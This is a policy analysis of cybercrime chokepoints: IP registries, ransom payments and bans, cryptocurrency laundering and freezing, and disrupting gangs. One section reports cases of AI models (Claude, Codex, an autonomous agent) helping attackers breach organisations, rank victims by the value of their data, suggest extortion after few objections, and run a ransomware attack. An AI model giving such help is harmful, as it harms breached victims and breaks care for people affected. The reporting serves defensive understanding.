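Attackers can avoid AI resellers by using open-weight models, can often do without their own domains, and can send traffic through machines they have already infected instead of paying for a VPN. They still need servers, but servers are easy to replace. Stark and Aeza had new companies ready within days, and MaxiDed's customers expected to lose machines. The number of suppliers depends on whether one counts the few criminal brands that attract much of the trade or the hundreds of ordinary hosting companies they draw on.

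The tightest chokepoint may be the registry that records who holds each block of IP addresses. Stark's escape depended on transferring its blocks from one company to another in the records of one such registry, RIPE NCC. Recorded Future argues that hosts with this much control over their addresses can keep rebranding unless RIPE NCC intervenes. RIPE NCC is a single organisation based in Amsterdam, so it is subject to EU law. A host would also struggle to replace a large stock of addresses quickly.

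Letting the registry refuse transfers on suspicion would be risky. Networks around the world trust it because it keeps accurate records and stays out of disputes about content. It could cut off an innocent company, and governments would soon ask it to refuse other transfers. A narrower rule, freezing transfers by companies on a sanctions list and their known affiliates, would avoid some of these problems. But the freeze would have to take effect before the list leaked, and it would not affect a marketplace like MaxiDed, which held no IP addresses of its own.

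## The case for stopping ransom payments

A ransomware crew can replace its servers or its access broker, but its income still depends on victims paying. If fewer victims paid, crews would earn less, whichever servers, brokers or AI models they used.

### Was access ever the limit?

This view builds on *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They argue that so many organisations are poorly protected that criminals have never run short of victims. Crews keep using whatever works and innovate mainly when their income falls. When ransomware took off in the late 2010s, it relied on many of the techniques that banking malware had used for nearly a decade, but the business had changed. Criminals targeted organisations instead of individuals, fitted the demand to the victim, split the work among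 specialists and collected in cryptocurrency. If Lyne and MacColl are right, a flood of newly found software flaws gives criminals more vulnerable targets when they already had more than they needed.

Their main example is the Cl0p group, which in 2023 exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program used by companies. Cl0p got data on more than a thousand victims at once and showed signs of struggling to manage so many. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) allows a rough check, because it gives estimates of how many organisations paid in each of Cl0p's campaigns. Coveware negotiates with extortionists on behalf of victims.

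| Cl0p campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Payers this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | Nearly 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded | None |

Cl0p had about 20 times as many victims from MOVEit as from GoAnywhere, but only two or three times as many paid. Part of the reason may be that Cl0p had more victims than it could handle. Coveware's explanation is that many victims could work out for themselves what had been taken, so they had less need to deal with Cl0p. In a fifth campaign, against Oracle business software in 2025, most victims couldn't tell what had been taken and the data was often sensitive, yet very few negotiated or paid. Coveware thinks companies have learned that paying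 for silence does them little good. On either explanation, what limited Cl0p's income came after the break-in.

Lyne and MacColl do not call for a ban on payments, and their reasoning complicates the case for one. If criminals innovate when their income falls, a successful ban would push them to look for other ways to make money from stolen data. In March 2026 a criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened to sell data from ransomware attacks.

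### What a victim pays for

A ransomware crew has to persuade its victim to pay. It first sends samples or a list of the stolen files as proof, and it may unlock one file for free to show that its key works. It threatens to name the victim on a leak site and sets a deadline. The victim's negotiator checks the evidence and bargains over the price, but hiring a negotiator carries its own risk. solomonh's *The Ransomware Task Force report five years later* describes a negotiator for victim firms who pleaded guilty in a case about attacks with the BlackCat ransomware.

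After agreeing on a price with the criminals, the victim sends cryptocurrency in exchange for a decryption key, silence about the stolen data, or both. The victim can test a key right away, but it can never confirm that the criminals have deleted every copy of its files.

Backups make a decryption key worth less to the victim. Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example loses $60,000 for each day its factory is shut down, and that rebuilding its systems takes 20 days without a key and eight days with one. (These figures are invented.) The key saves 12 days, or $720,000. If keys work four times out of five, it is worth $576,000 on average, so paying a $500,000 ransom makes commercial sense. With tested backups, the company could be running again in nine days without the key. The key would then save only one day, worth $48,000 at the same odds.

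A criminal's promise not to publish stolen data is usually harder to value. If publication would cost the company $400,000, and paying lowers the chance of it from 70% to 50%, the promise is worth $80,000. Coveware adds that paying does not remove a company's legal duty to report the breach and does little to prevent lawsuits, so the company suffers some of the damage whether or not the criminals publish the data.

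Victims who pay a ransom seem unlikely to get what they paid for. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that police who raided LockBit in 2024 found stolen data that the group had promised to delete. In June 2026 a new group, Icarus, stole customer records through the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but it then emerged that a separate criminal group had kept samples and the victims' names. Victims who pay for decryption keys may not get them either. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the 2026 report by the incident response company S-RM, a ransomware operation called VanHelsing collapsed after a developer ran off with its money and its decryption keys.

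Some victims still pay large sums to keep stolen files from being published. The Silent Ransom group steals confidential files from law firms, often by phoning staff and posing as IT support, and collected several very large payments in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware expects the campaign to reach most of the 100 largest American law firms (*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails*, 2026).

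### Three AI-assisted hackers who may have earned very little

If access to victims is plentiful but ransom payments are scarce, a newcomer with a good AI model should be able to break in but struggle to make money. Uren (2026), in *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*, finds this pattern in three cases from the first half of 2026. The original reports on those cases are clearer about the hacking than about whether the attackers made money.

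One hacker breached nine Mexican government bodies. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that the hacker took 195 million citizen records between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The security firm Gambit investigated, and Uren's *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation* (2026) recounts that the hacker was inside a server at the national tax authority a little over 20 minutes after first instructing Claude. Uren later wrote that the hacker struggled to turn the access into cash. But the hacker had also built a service for forging tax certificates, which doesn't depend on the victim paying, so the case may show someone avoiding extortion instead of failing at it.

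The second hacker, probably a young man in Addis Ababa, breached at least 14 companies. He had copied his AI agents onto someone else's server, and its owner found them and passed the files to researchers. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* is based on more than 1,000 recorded sessions. In one session, Claude wrote a report titled "Goldmine" that ranked the victims by how much their stolen data might fetch. The models objected only ten times, and Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* notes that most objections came when he asked how to make money from the data. He eventually got a list of suggestions, including extortion and selling the access.

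The logs don't confirm that he earned anything, but they record only his conversations with AI agents, and he could have made a sale elsewhere. He was also careless enough to have Claude edit a CV with his full name on it, so his failure (if he did fail) may be better evidence about beginners than about extortion.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report from the security firm Sysdig, describes an AI agent that broke into a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. The agent displayed the encryption key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. Uren also treats the payment address as a blunder, since it is the example address in Bitcoin's own documentation. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin, so Clark leaves open whether the agent copied it from its training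 data or the agent's operator controls the wallet.

Clark considers this the first ransomware operation run from end to end by an AI model. Lyne and MacColl disagree, saying that a person still chose the targets and built the infrastructure. Either way, the agent's failure to save a key would be easy to correct in a later version.

Three cases are a small sample, and the way they came to light favours failures. Researchers could study the Ethiopian hacker closely because he was careless, and careless criminals are probably worse at collecting money too. Satter (2026) reported for Reuters on another AI-assisted spree, against seven companies, and Anthropic described a campaign in 2025 in which Claude Code helped an extortionist choose which data to steal and write the demands. Uren contrasts the three with established groups that use AI and sometimes get paid. The three cases fit the theory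 that hacking skill alone brings in little money, but they can't show how long that will last, and some groups already use AI to negotiate.

### How many victims pay

Estimates of the payment rate differ mainly because they cover different victims. Coveware, S-RM and the security firm GuidePoint each report on their own clients; GuidePoint's figures appear in Hinton (2026), *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*. Sophos's survey of victims instead gives the rate for those whose data the attackers encrypted.

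| Measured by | Period | Victims counted | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-RM | 2025 | Its ransomware clients | 24%, up from 14% in 2024 |
| Coveware | Last quarter of 2025 | Its clients | About 20% |
| Coveware | Second quarter of 2026 | Clients who suffered only data theft | 15% |
| GuidePoint | Third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations | Just under 21%, down from 50% of 18 a year earlier |
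| Sophos | 2026 survey | Victims with encrypted data | 48% |

The Sophos figure is closer to the others than it looks. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks it surveyed, and 48% of those victims paid. That is 27% of all victims, not counting anyone who paid only to keep stolen data from being published. S-RM's rise is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Its clients may have been different, which is a reason not to read too much into any one firm's trend. If three GuidePoint clients had decided differently, its payment rate would have changed by ten percentage points.

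Coveware said its overall payment rate reached another record low in the second quarter of 2026, and it credits better backups and recovery planning for much of the long decline. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software and so benefits from that explanation. Still, S-RM found that 69% of victims had mostly usable backups, and that manufacturers, for whom downtime is especially expensive, paid more often than any other sector, at 37%. Both findings fit the idea that victims buy a decryption key when recovering without it would be more expensive. But S-RM also confirmed data theft in 80% of its ransomware cases, so backups alone would seldom have ended the extortion.

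The average payment by GuidePoint clients who paid rose from $240,000 to $321,000. But nine of 18 clients paid in the earlier period and only six of 29 in the later one, so the criminals' total income fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million, and their income per case fell 45%, from $120,000 to about $66,000. Averages can mislead when a few victims pay very large sums. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware's average payment nearly tripled to $1.88 million, largely because of Silent Ransom, while its median halved to $150,000.

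Chainalysis estimates that ransomware payments across the whole market totaled $820 million in 2025, 8% less than in 2024. It expects to find more 2025 payments, which could take the total above $900 million and turn the fall into a slight rise. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the median payment in Chainalysis's data rose 368%, to nearly $60,000.

Attacks kept increasing while the payment rate fell. The Ransomware Task Force counted about 3,000 reported incidents in 2022 and 8,000 in 2025. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, along with more active groups. Leak sites mostly name victims who have refused to pay, so more refusals may explain part of any rise in their counts. But refusal on this scale hasn't driven crews out of business. The invented crew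 from earlier would still make $192,000 a month if only 15% of its victims paid, more than it made before AI did its hacking.

### Bans, reporting and insurance

Refusing to pay a ransom costs the victim money and mostly benefits other people, because the criminals have less to spend on the next attack. A company weighing its own losses has no reason to count that benefit, which is the main argument for regulating ransom payments. Governments have tried several kinds of rules.

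| Place | Rule | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, since 2021 | No paying, and no communicating with the attackers | State agencies and local governments |
| Florida, since 2022 | No paying | State agencies, counties and municipalities |
| France, since 2023 | Insurers can compensate a victim only if it files a complaint within 72 hours of learning of the attack | Businesses and professionals insured against cyberattacks |
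| Australia, since May 2025 | Victims must report a payment within 72 hours | Businesses with turnover above A$3 million, and some critical infrastructure |
| United Kingdom (proposed) | No paying for some; others must notify the government before they pay | Ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure, notification for everyone else |

North Carolina and Florida are a weak test of a ban, because crews that pick victims from whatever access they happen to have may not know or care what a state's law says about its school districts. A proper evaluation would compare attacks on public bodies there with those in similar states over several years, but the data would probably be incomplete, because an official who has paid illegally is unlikely to report it. In the Sophos survey, 72% of state and local government organisations paid, more than in any other sector, which suggests that bans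 cover the right victims. Those organisations were spread over many countries, so the figure doesn't show whether public bodies in North Carolina or Florida obey the law.

Britain's plan goes further. In July 2025, after a public consultation, the government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, including the health service, and by operators of critical infrastructure. Other companies would have to tell the government before paying, and officials could then warn them if the money might reach a sanctioned group. The cyber security bill that ministers introduced that November did not contain the ban, so it would need separate legislation.

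Australia's ransom reporting law leaves victims free to pay. It is meant to show the government how much money is going to whom, and DLA Piper describes it as the first of its kind. Ransomware cases in Australia rose by 27% in 2025, while the number of organisations named on leak sites across Asia-Pacific rose by 59%. The difference should not be credited to the law, because the reporting duty applied for only seven months of that year, the two figures may not count the same thing, and criminals have little reason to avoid a country because victims there must report payments.

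Reporting would also improve the data on attacks and payments. Megan Stifel, who runs the Ransomware Task Force, says nobody has solid figures on either. For example, she says the payer of the largest known ransom, $75 million, is still unidentified. Prompt reports also give investigators a payment address while the money may still be moving. Stifel says some governments, particularly the United States, have been slow to put their own laws into effect.

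Insurance makes it easier for a victim to pay a ransom if it reimburses the payment, and easier to refuse if it covers lost income and rebuilding. GuidePoint, many of whose clients are insured, says only that insurance can shape the decision. An insurer that covers both ransoms and recovery costs will tend to prefer whichever is cheaper, so it can probably help most by requiring tested backups before selling the policy. France's rule lets victims decide whether to pay but makes it harder to pay quietly and claim the money back.

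### The objections to a ban

If ransom payments were banned, some victims would pay in secret, and Stifel fears this would begin a "game of chicken" between them and the criminals. The criminals could also threaten to expose a company that had paid illegally. That company would have reason to avoid the police, who can sometimes help. The FBI's decryption tool for BlackCat, for example, let hundreds of victims restore their systems without paying.

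Hospitals are the hardest case. Downtime costs a factory money, but a hospital without its records may have to delay treatment. In 2025 a ransomware attack hit DaVita, a kidney dialysis provider. Exempting hospitals from a payment ban would make them more attractive targets, because they would be among the few victims still allowed to pay. Britain proposes to include them, which assumes that criminals will notice the ban and believe it before patients are harmed. The task force could not agree on whether to recommend a ban. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry body, thinks a ban makes no sense until most organisations meet minimum security standards.

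Disruption can also cost far more than the ransom. The Record reports that the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what Chainalysis estimates all ransomware crews received that year. Nobody knows how much of that damage a decryption key would have prevented. But a government that forbids companies to buy keys should expect requests for financial help, and a ban without money for emergency recovery would leave victims to bear the whole cost.

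Crews could also move to victims outside the ban. If a ban covered a third of the 50 networks that the invented crew enters each month, about 33 would remain, nearly three times as many as the crew can negotiate with, so its income might not change at all. Plentiful access makes payment look like the right place to act, but it also helps crews withstand a partial ban. S-RM already sees newer groups turning to less mature markets in Asia-Pacific, though there is no sign that bans caused this. A ban covering all companies would leave crews fewer places to go, but it would need a government willing to prosecute a firm that paid to survive.

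### Is payment a chokepoint?

Extortion crews depend on victims paying ransoms. Other criminals make money without them, and the Mexican hacker's forgery service and Leak Bazaar are early signs of what extortion crews might turn to instead. So far extortion appears to be much more profitable, which is why falling payment rates hurt these crews.

Thousands of separate organisations decide whether to pay ransoms, which makes payments harder to stop than if a few suppliers controlled them. But a much smaller group of negotiators, breach lawyers and insurers advises many of these organisations, so a rule for those firms would reach a large share of the payments. It would miss small businesses that handle attacks without advisers.

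Crews can easily move on from one victim who refuses to pay, but not from a general decline in willingness to pay. The decline in Coveware's payment figures since 2020 came mostly without bans, as companies improved their backups and learned that criminals' promises not to publish stolen data were worth little. That kind of change is slow, but no group can undo it by registering a new company or choosing a new name.

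The clearest advantage of targeting ransom payments is that authorities can reach the victims who make them. Unlike most of the people running StealC or Stark, victims are registered businesses and public bodies with addresses, auditors and something to lose, so a government could order them immediately not to pay. But the order would fall on organizations that criminals have just robbed, which is why most governments have so far limited outright bans to their own agencies.

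## The case for blocking the cash-out of stolen cryptocurrency

Criminals collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, which they then have to cash out. Thieves who steal cryptocurrency from an exchange have to do the same with larger sums. The case for intervening at this step starts from research in the early 2010s on spam and bank fraud, which found that criminals could replace almost everything they used except the people who handled their money.

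### Three banks behind the spam trade

Much of the spam of 2010 advertised online shops that sold prescription drugs, fake luxury goods or pirated software. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced this trade from the spam message to the delivery of the goods. Over three months they collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited the shops and recorded which companies supplied the domain names and servers. They also placed more than 100 orders and worked with the bank that had issued their cards to identify the banks that received the money.

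A shop that takes cards needs an account with an acquiring bank, which collects payments for it through the Visa or Mastercard network. If the shop cheats its customers or vanishes, the acquiring bank is liable for the refunds, so most banks avoid sellers of unlicensed pills. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%.

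Although one Russian registrar had sold almost 40% of the domains, a spammer could buy new ones in bulk for under a dollar each and rent a virtual server from a bulletproof host for as little as $30 a month. Opening a new merchant account, however, took days or weeks. Even middlemen who specialised in risky shops asked for at least five days, and they withheld part of the shop's income to cover complaints.

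The researchers kept ordering for another four months. Many shops changed banks, but they moved among those already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American banks refuse to settle certain card payments with the listed banks. A few test purchases could update the list faster than a shop could open an account elsewhere. They called this "a rare asymmetry" in the defenders' favour. All their orders went through Visa. They also assumed that every site of one brand used the same bank, which repeat orders mostly confirmed.

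### What happened when the card networks acted

Visa soon moved in this direction, tightening its rules for online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeits in June 2011. From that November, brand owners made purchases from these shops and reported the accounts that received the payments. Banks that did nothing about the reports risked fines.

In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the effect using 429 successful orders over two years from 40 shop operators, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. Whenever an operator stopped using an account, they recorded where that operator's next order went.

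| Accounts that went out of use | Next order at the same bank | Next order at a different bank | No further successful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint (185 accounts) | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Complaint, drug sellers (32 accounts) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Complaint, software sellers (16 accounts) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

A complaint usually forced the operator to find another bank, and the old bank often kept the money it had withheld, which could exceed $1 million. The complaints covered every software operator, and the brand owner pursued each new account as it appeared. The software trade collapsed, and one participant wrote on a Russian-language forum that "the sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's term for pirated software.

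The drug sellers fared better, losing the ability to take payments no more often after a complaint than without one, though 32 accounts is a small sample. To weed out investigators, they began phoning customers and asking for scanned identity documents or prescriptions. Many genuine customers gave up too, and one advertiser reported that only about 10% of the orders they brought in were going through. The sellers also disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug payments with a false category rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70%.

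Some software shops tried PayPal and Bitcoin after losing their card accounts, without success. Their customers were used to cards and could buy elsewhere.

In 2014, researchers ran a similar experiment on booters, websites that flood a target with traffic for a fee to knock it offline. They watched the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks, then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which suspended accounts after investigating. The average account's lifespan then fell from almost eight days to a little over three. PayPal payment was unavailable 63% of the time, up from 20%, and seven booters closed. Most of the others added Bitcoin or another payment method, but many kept opening PayPal accounts and losing the money in them, so the alternatives were probably bringing in fewer customers. The monitoring ended less than seven weeks after the reports began, too soon to tell whether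 the damage lasted.

### Stolen passwords without money mules

The bottleneck in bank fraud was keeping the stolen money. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) starts from a US rule that requires banks to refund consumers when thieves empty their accounts electronically. Banks can afford these refunds only if they can reverse the transfers, so a thief with a stolen password can move the money but cannot keep it.

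The thief's solution is a money mule, someone who receives stolen money in their own account and sends it on by a route nobody can reverse, such as Western Union. Suppose the thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule, who has then lost $8,100 to the thief.

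Most money mules carry out a single transfer. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year, so emptying all those accounts would have taken about 300,000 mules. *Phishing and Money Mules*, an earlier paper, had already identified mule recruitment as the apparent bottleneck in online fraud. Prices also suggested that emptying accounts was hard. Stolen bank logins sold for at most about 5% of the money in the account, and nobody who could easily empty the account would have sold the login for so little.

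The argument covers only American consumers. In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff (2012) relays the journalist Brian Krebs's objection that small and mid-sized businesses, which don't get the same refunds, bear most of the losses. Banks can still reverse many of those transfers. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from businesses and other organisations totalling about $5.0 million, of which banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million.

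### Who can stop stolen cryptocurrency on its way out

A cryptocurrency transfer is final as soon as the network confirms it, so a ransomware crew gets its money in a form that no bank can reverse, which is the main thing bank fraudsters need money mules for. The crew's remaining problem is that every transfer appears on a public ledger, the blockchain, where tracing firms can follow the coins and link addresses to known criminals or companies. The crew launders the coins to try to hide this trail before the money reaches a business that checks where it came from.

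| Route | What it does for the criminal | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Swap services | Change one cryptocurrency into another, often without asking who the customer is | The operator, if there is one |
| Mixers | Pool many people's coins and pay out different ones | The operator; nobody, if the mixer is code that runs by itself |
| Stablecoins | Hold a steady value, usually one dollar per coin | The issuer, which can freeze coins at any address |
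| Centralised exchanges | Change cryptocurrency into ordinary money | The exchange, its supervisor or a court |
| Over-the-counter brokers | Buy large amounts privately for cash or a bank transfer | Police where the broker works |

Criminals often use cryptocurrency that a company can freeze. Bitcoin Magazine reports that stablecoins made up 84% of illicit cryptocurrency volume in 2025, because they are easy to trade and their price is stable. Tether and Circle issue most stablecoins, and either company can freeze its coins at a given address. North Korean thieves are more careful, and according to The Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers* (2026), they move stolen funds through thousands of temporary wallets and convert them to bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

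Defenders have also lost the speed advantage they had over spammers. Chainalysis's January 2026 study of laundering, republished by Asia Times, describes "Black U" services, which buy cryptocurrency that they openly advertise as criminal. In the last quarter of 2025, these services cleared their largest transactions in an average of 1.6 minutes. An exchange employee needs longer than that to read a police request and check that it is genuine.

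### How many ways out are there?

The evidence on concentration is weaker than it was for spam. *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), a study of criminal activity on Ethereum and Tron, concludes that laundering routes converge on stablecoins, centralised exchanges and certain intermediaries. The LockBit leak is smaller-scale evidence of the same pattern.

Chainalysis's totals suggest a more scattered market. It estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. The fastest-growing part is a group of Chinese-language networks that sell laundering through the messaging app Telegram and handled $16.1 billion, about a fifth of the total. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports nearly 1,800 active wallets in these networks, or about $9 million per wallet. One organisation can control several wallets,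 and Chainalysis found near-identical websites and adverts that may belong to a single organisation. Even so, a fifth of the market spread over 1,800 wallets looks much less concentrated than 95% in three banks.

The networks also use money mules. Recruiters rent bank and exchange accounts from ordinary people, and their adverts warn that the account holder bears all the legal and financial consequences. Stolen money can therefore still leave through a mainstream exchange under a stranger's name. Chainalysis reports a steady decline in the use of centralised exchanges for some scam proceeds, and suggests that the exchanges' ability to freeze funds may be the reason. If so, freezing works well enough to drive criminals away from the exchanges that do it, but they use the brokers instead.

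Florêncio and Herley's reasoning about prices can be used to test how hard cash-out now is. Black U services sometimes trade criminal cryptocurrency at 10% to 20% below the normal rate, so a thief in 2025 could apparently get 80% to 90% of its face value, compared with at most 5% for a stolen bank login in 2011. Customers may not get the advertised rates, and coins from a famous theft probably sell for less. But the gap is so large that cash-out can hardly be the scarce skill it was in bank fraud.

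Part of the demand for illicit cryptocurrency comes from wealthy people trying to move money out of China. Tom Keatinge, a financial crime specialist at RUSI, told Chainalysis that the laundering networks grew out of China's limits on moving money abroad. A wealthy person in China has yuan and wants dollars outside the country, while a criminal has cryptocurrency outside China and wants to get rid of it. A broker matches the two. The demand from people in China will last as long as the limits do.

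### Sanctions on exchanges, marketplaces and mixers

Sanctions have a mixed record against these services. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022, but Garantex kept operating for almost three years, until American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites in March 2025. Five months later the Treasury sanctioned Grinex, which it described as Garantex's successor. Sanctioned hosting companies have followed a similar pattern. Sanctions constrain businesses that want to deal with the United States, and Garantex's customers could manage without such businesses.

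Huione, the Cambodian group whose cloud account US authorities seized in June 2026, ran a marketplace where launderers advertised and buyers left deposits in escrow. The Treasury's financial crime bureau labelled the group a primary money laundering concern to cut it off from American banks, and Telegram removed some of the marketplace's accounts. According to the study that Asia Times republished, the vendors continued without interruption because most already advertised on several platforms. Chainalysis concludes that the authorities have to go after the vendors as well as the places where they advertise. Brand owners destroyed the pirated-software trade in much the same way, by pursuing every operator.

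Mixers, unlike banks, raise the question of whether a government can sanction software. Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as code on a blockchain, and nobody, including its creators, can switch it off. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, a US appeals court ruled in 2024 that unchangeable code isn't property the Treasury can block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. Sanctions could still weaken such a mixer by scaring off honest users, because a mixer hides each coin among other people's coins and a smaller pool hides it less well. They would not stop a thief who is already under sanctions from using it.

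### The Bybit theft

North Korea is the hardest case, because its hackers work for a government that will never extradite them. In 2025 they stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency, roughly 59% of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). About $1.46 billion of that came from a single theft in February from the exchange Bybit. The FBI found that the hackers got in through the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform that Bybit relied on (Fortune, 2026).

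The thieves then made thousands of transfers to overwhelm the people following them, a tactic that Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* calls flooding the zone. They had stolen mainly ether, which has no issuer who can freeze it, so defenders had to wait for the money to reach a business willing to help. Bybit offered bounties and published a list of who was cooperating, which included seven exchanges. Cryptonewz's *Bybit CEO* reports that eXch, a swap service that didn't ask its customers for identification, refused to freeze anything.

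In an early count by Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, 77% of the stolen funds were still traceable, 20% could no longer be traced and 3% were frozen. By 21 April, ForkLog reports, the shares were 68.6%, 27.6% and 3.8%. The thieves had moved another 8% of the money out of sight, while defenders had frozen less than 1% more. The frozen share comes to about $54 million of the $1.4 billion total. Tracing the rest shows which address holds the money but doesn't give anyone the power to take it back.

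TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes $7.4 billion of thefts in 2026 to North Korea, more than in the previous nine years together. About $6 billion of this came from a single attack on the exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *DOJ Interdicts $2.7B in North Korea and Cartel Crypto Schemes* (2026), an AI-written article on a trade site, reports that the US Justice Department has restrained over $1.2 billion of the $6 billion, so nobody may move it while the case continues. *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million After Hack by Lazarus Group* (Miller, 2026) reports that the security council of Arbitrum, a blockchain network, froze $70 million after the April theft from the KelpDAO platform.

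| Theft | Amount taken | Frozen, blocked or reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five US bank thefts, about 2010–11 | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | 80% |
| Bybit, February 2025 | About $1.4 billion | About $54 million by April 2025 | 4% |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | About $292 million | $70 million | 24% |
| Binance, 2026 | About $6 billion | Over $1.2 billion | 20% |

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the bank cases are a handful that reached the press and the KelpDAO figure counts one freeze. Frozen money may also take years to reach its owner. The 2026 results are clearly better than Bybit's, but after losing 20%, the Binance thieves still had about $4.8 billion, more than twice North Korea's total for 2025.

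The hypothetical ransomware crew described earlier shows how such rates would affect an ordinary gang. It keeps $480,000 a month after laundering, of which $384,000 is profit. Its profit would fall to about $365,000 if the authorities froze 4% of the $480,000, and to $288,000 if they froze 20%. The crew would lose money only if they froze more than 80%, about the rate that American banks achieved in those five thefts.

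### Objections to wider controls

Freezing depends on someone being willing to do it, and eXch and Garantex were not. Each exchange that starts to cooperate also makes the remaining ones more attractive to launderers. Supporters answer that an uncooperative exchange is useful to launderers only if it can trade with larger exchanges, which could refuse its coins. Levchenko and colleagues proposed something similar for the spammers' banks. Refusing the coins would work best if the large exchanges acted together, and they would lose business by doing so.

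Some services that call themselves decentralised can still freeze funds. Arbitrum's council was able to freeze the KelpDAO money because it had kept emergency powers over the network. Those powers could also be used to freeze the savings of a dissident or the funds of an opponent in a lawsuit, and governments now know that they exist. Developers who want to avoid requests to freeze funds can build systems they have no control over, like Tornado Cash, so pressure on services that can act may lead developers to build more systems of this kind.

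A ban on mixers would expose criminals, but it would also seriously reduce the privacy of legitimate users. Anyone who learns a person's bitcoin address can see its balance and every payment made from it, so an employee paid in cryptocurrency may want a mixer to keep their finances private. Allowing mixers that screen out coins from known thefts could protect some of these users.

Screening software can freeze far more innocent customers than launderers, because so few customers are launderers. In an invented example, an exchange has a million customers, of whom 100 are launderers, and its software catches 90% of launderers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will freeze 90 launderers and about 10,000 innocent people. Some of the innocent people will have accepted coins that a thief held several owners earlier. An exchange can reduce the harm by freezing only the suspect payment, or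 by having a person review each case quickly, but this gives real launderers more time. When an account is rented, the freeze falls on the person whose name is on it while the organiser moves on to the next one, much as American banks recovered their money from the mules.

### Why the spam result carries over only in part

Spammers depended on customers who wanted to pay by card. When card payments stopped, those customers shopped elsewhere, and a broker could not solve that problem for the shop. A ransomware victim whose factory has stopped will go to the trouble of buying bitcoin, and a thief who robs an exchange needs no customers. Neither crime depends on a card payment that Visa could block.

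The card networks also had contracts with every bank in the chain, so they could fine a bank in Azerbaijan from California. Cryptocurrency has no organisation with that reach. The stablecoin issuers come closest, because they are few, their coins account for most illicit volume, and they can act without going through a foreign court. Criminals can switch from stablecoins to bitcoin or ether, as the most careful ones already do, but they then face price swings and have to find a broker who will take the coins.

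Of the four tests, cash-out does best on the first, because most criminal profits eventually have to become ordinary money, even though criminals can pay brokers and hosting companies in cryptocurrency. There are few issuers and large exchanges, but many brokers stand between them and the criminals. These brokers recover quickly from disruption, as Huione's vendors showed. Authorities can reach issuers and exchanges most easily, whereas many brokers work in places where foreign police have little influence.

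Tracing makes the old method easier in one respect. McCoy's team had to invent customers, phone numbers and delivery addresses to learn which bank handled a shop's payments, while anyone can follow a blockchain payment without the launderer noticing. Investigators could map a broker's accounts before acting against any of them, then ask every issuer and exchange involved to freeze them on the same day. The campaign against pirated software succeeded because it was similarly thorough, and judging by the figures for Bybit, following the money one transfer at a time seems too slow.

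## The case for breaking up criminal groups and their reputations

A ransomware gang's victim has to believe the gang will keep its word before paying. Supporters of going after the gangs see this trust as the weak point of the business. Police can damage it by publishing what they know about a gang as well as by making arrests, and AI gives the gang no quick way to repair it. The best evidence comes from Operation Cronos, the international police campaign that hit the LockBit gang in February 2024. Computer Weekly reports that LockBit was at one point behind more than a quarter of all known ransomware attacks.

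### Why extortionists need a good name

Max Smeets, who wrote the book *Ransom War*, describes a "ransomware trust paradox". According to SentinelOne's summary of his argument, ransomware gangs, unlike spies, publicise their break-ins because they need victims to believe that paying will bring back their files and delete the stolen copies. Journalists and security firms help by making the gangs' names familiar.

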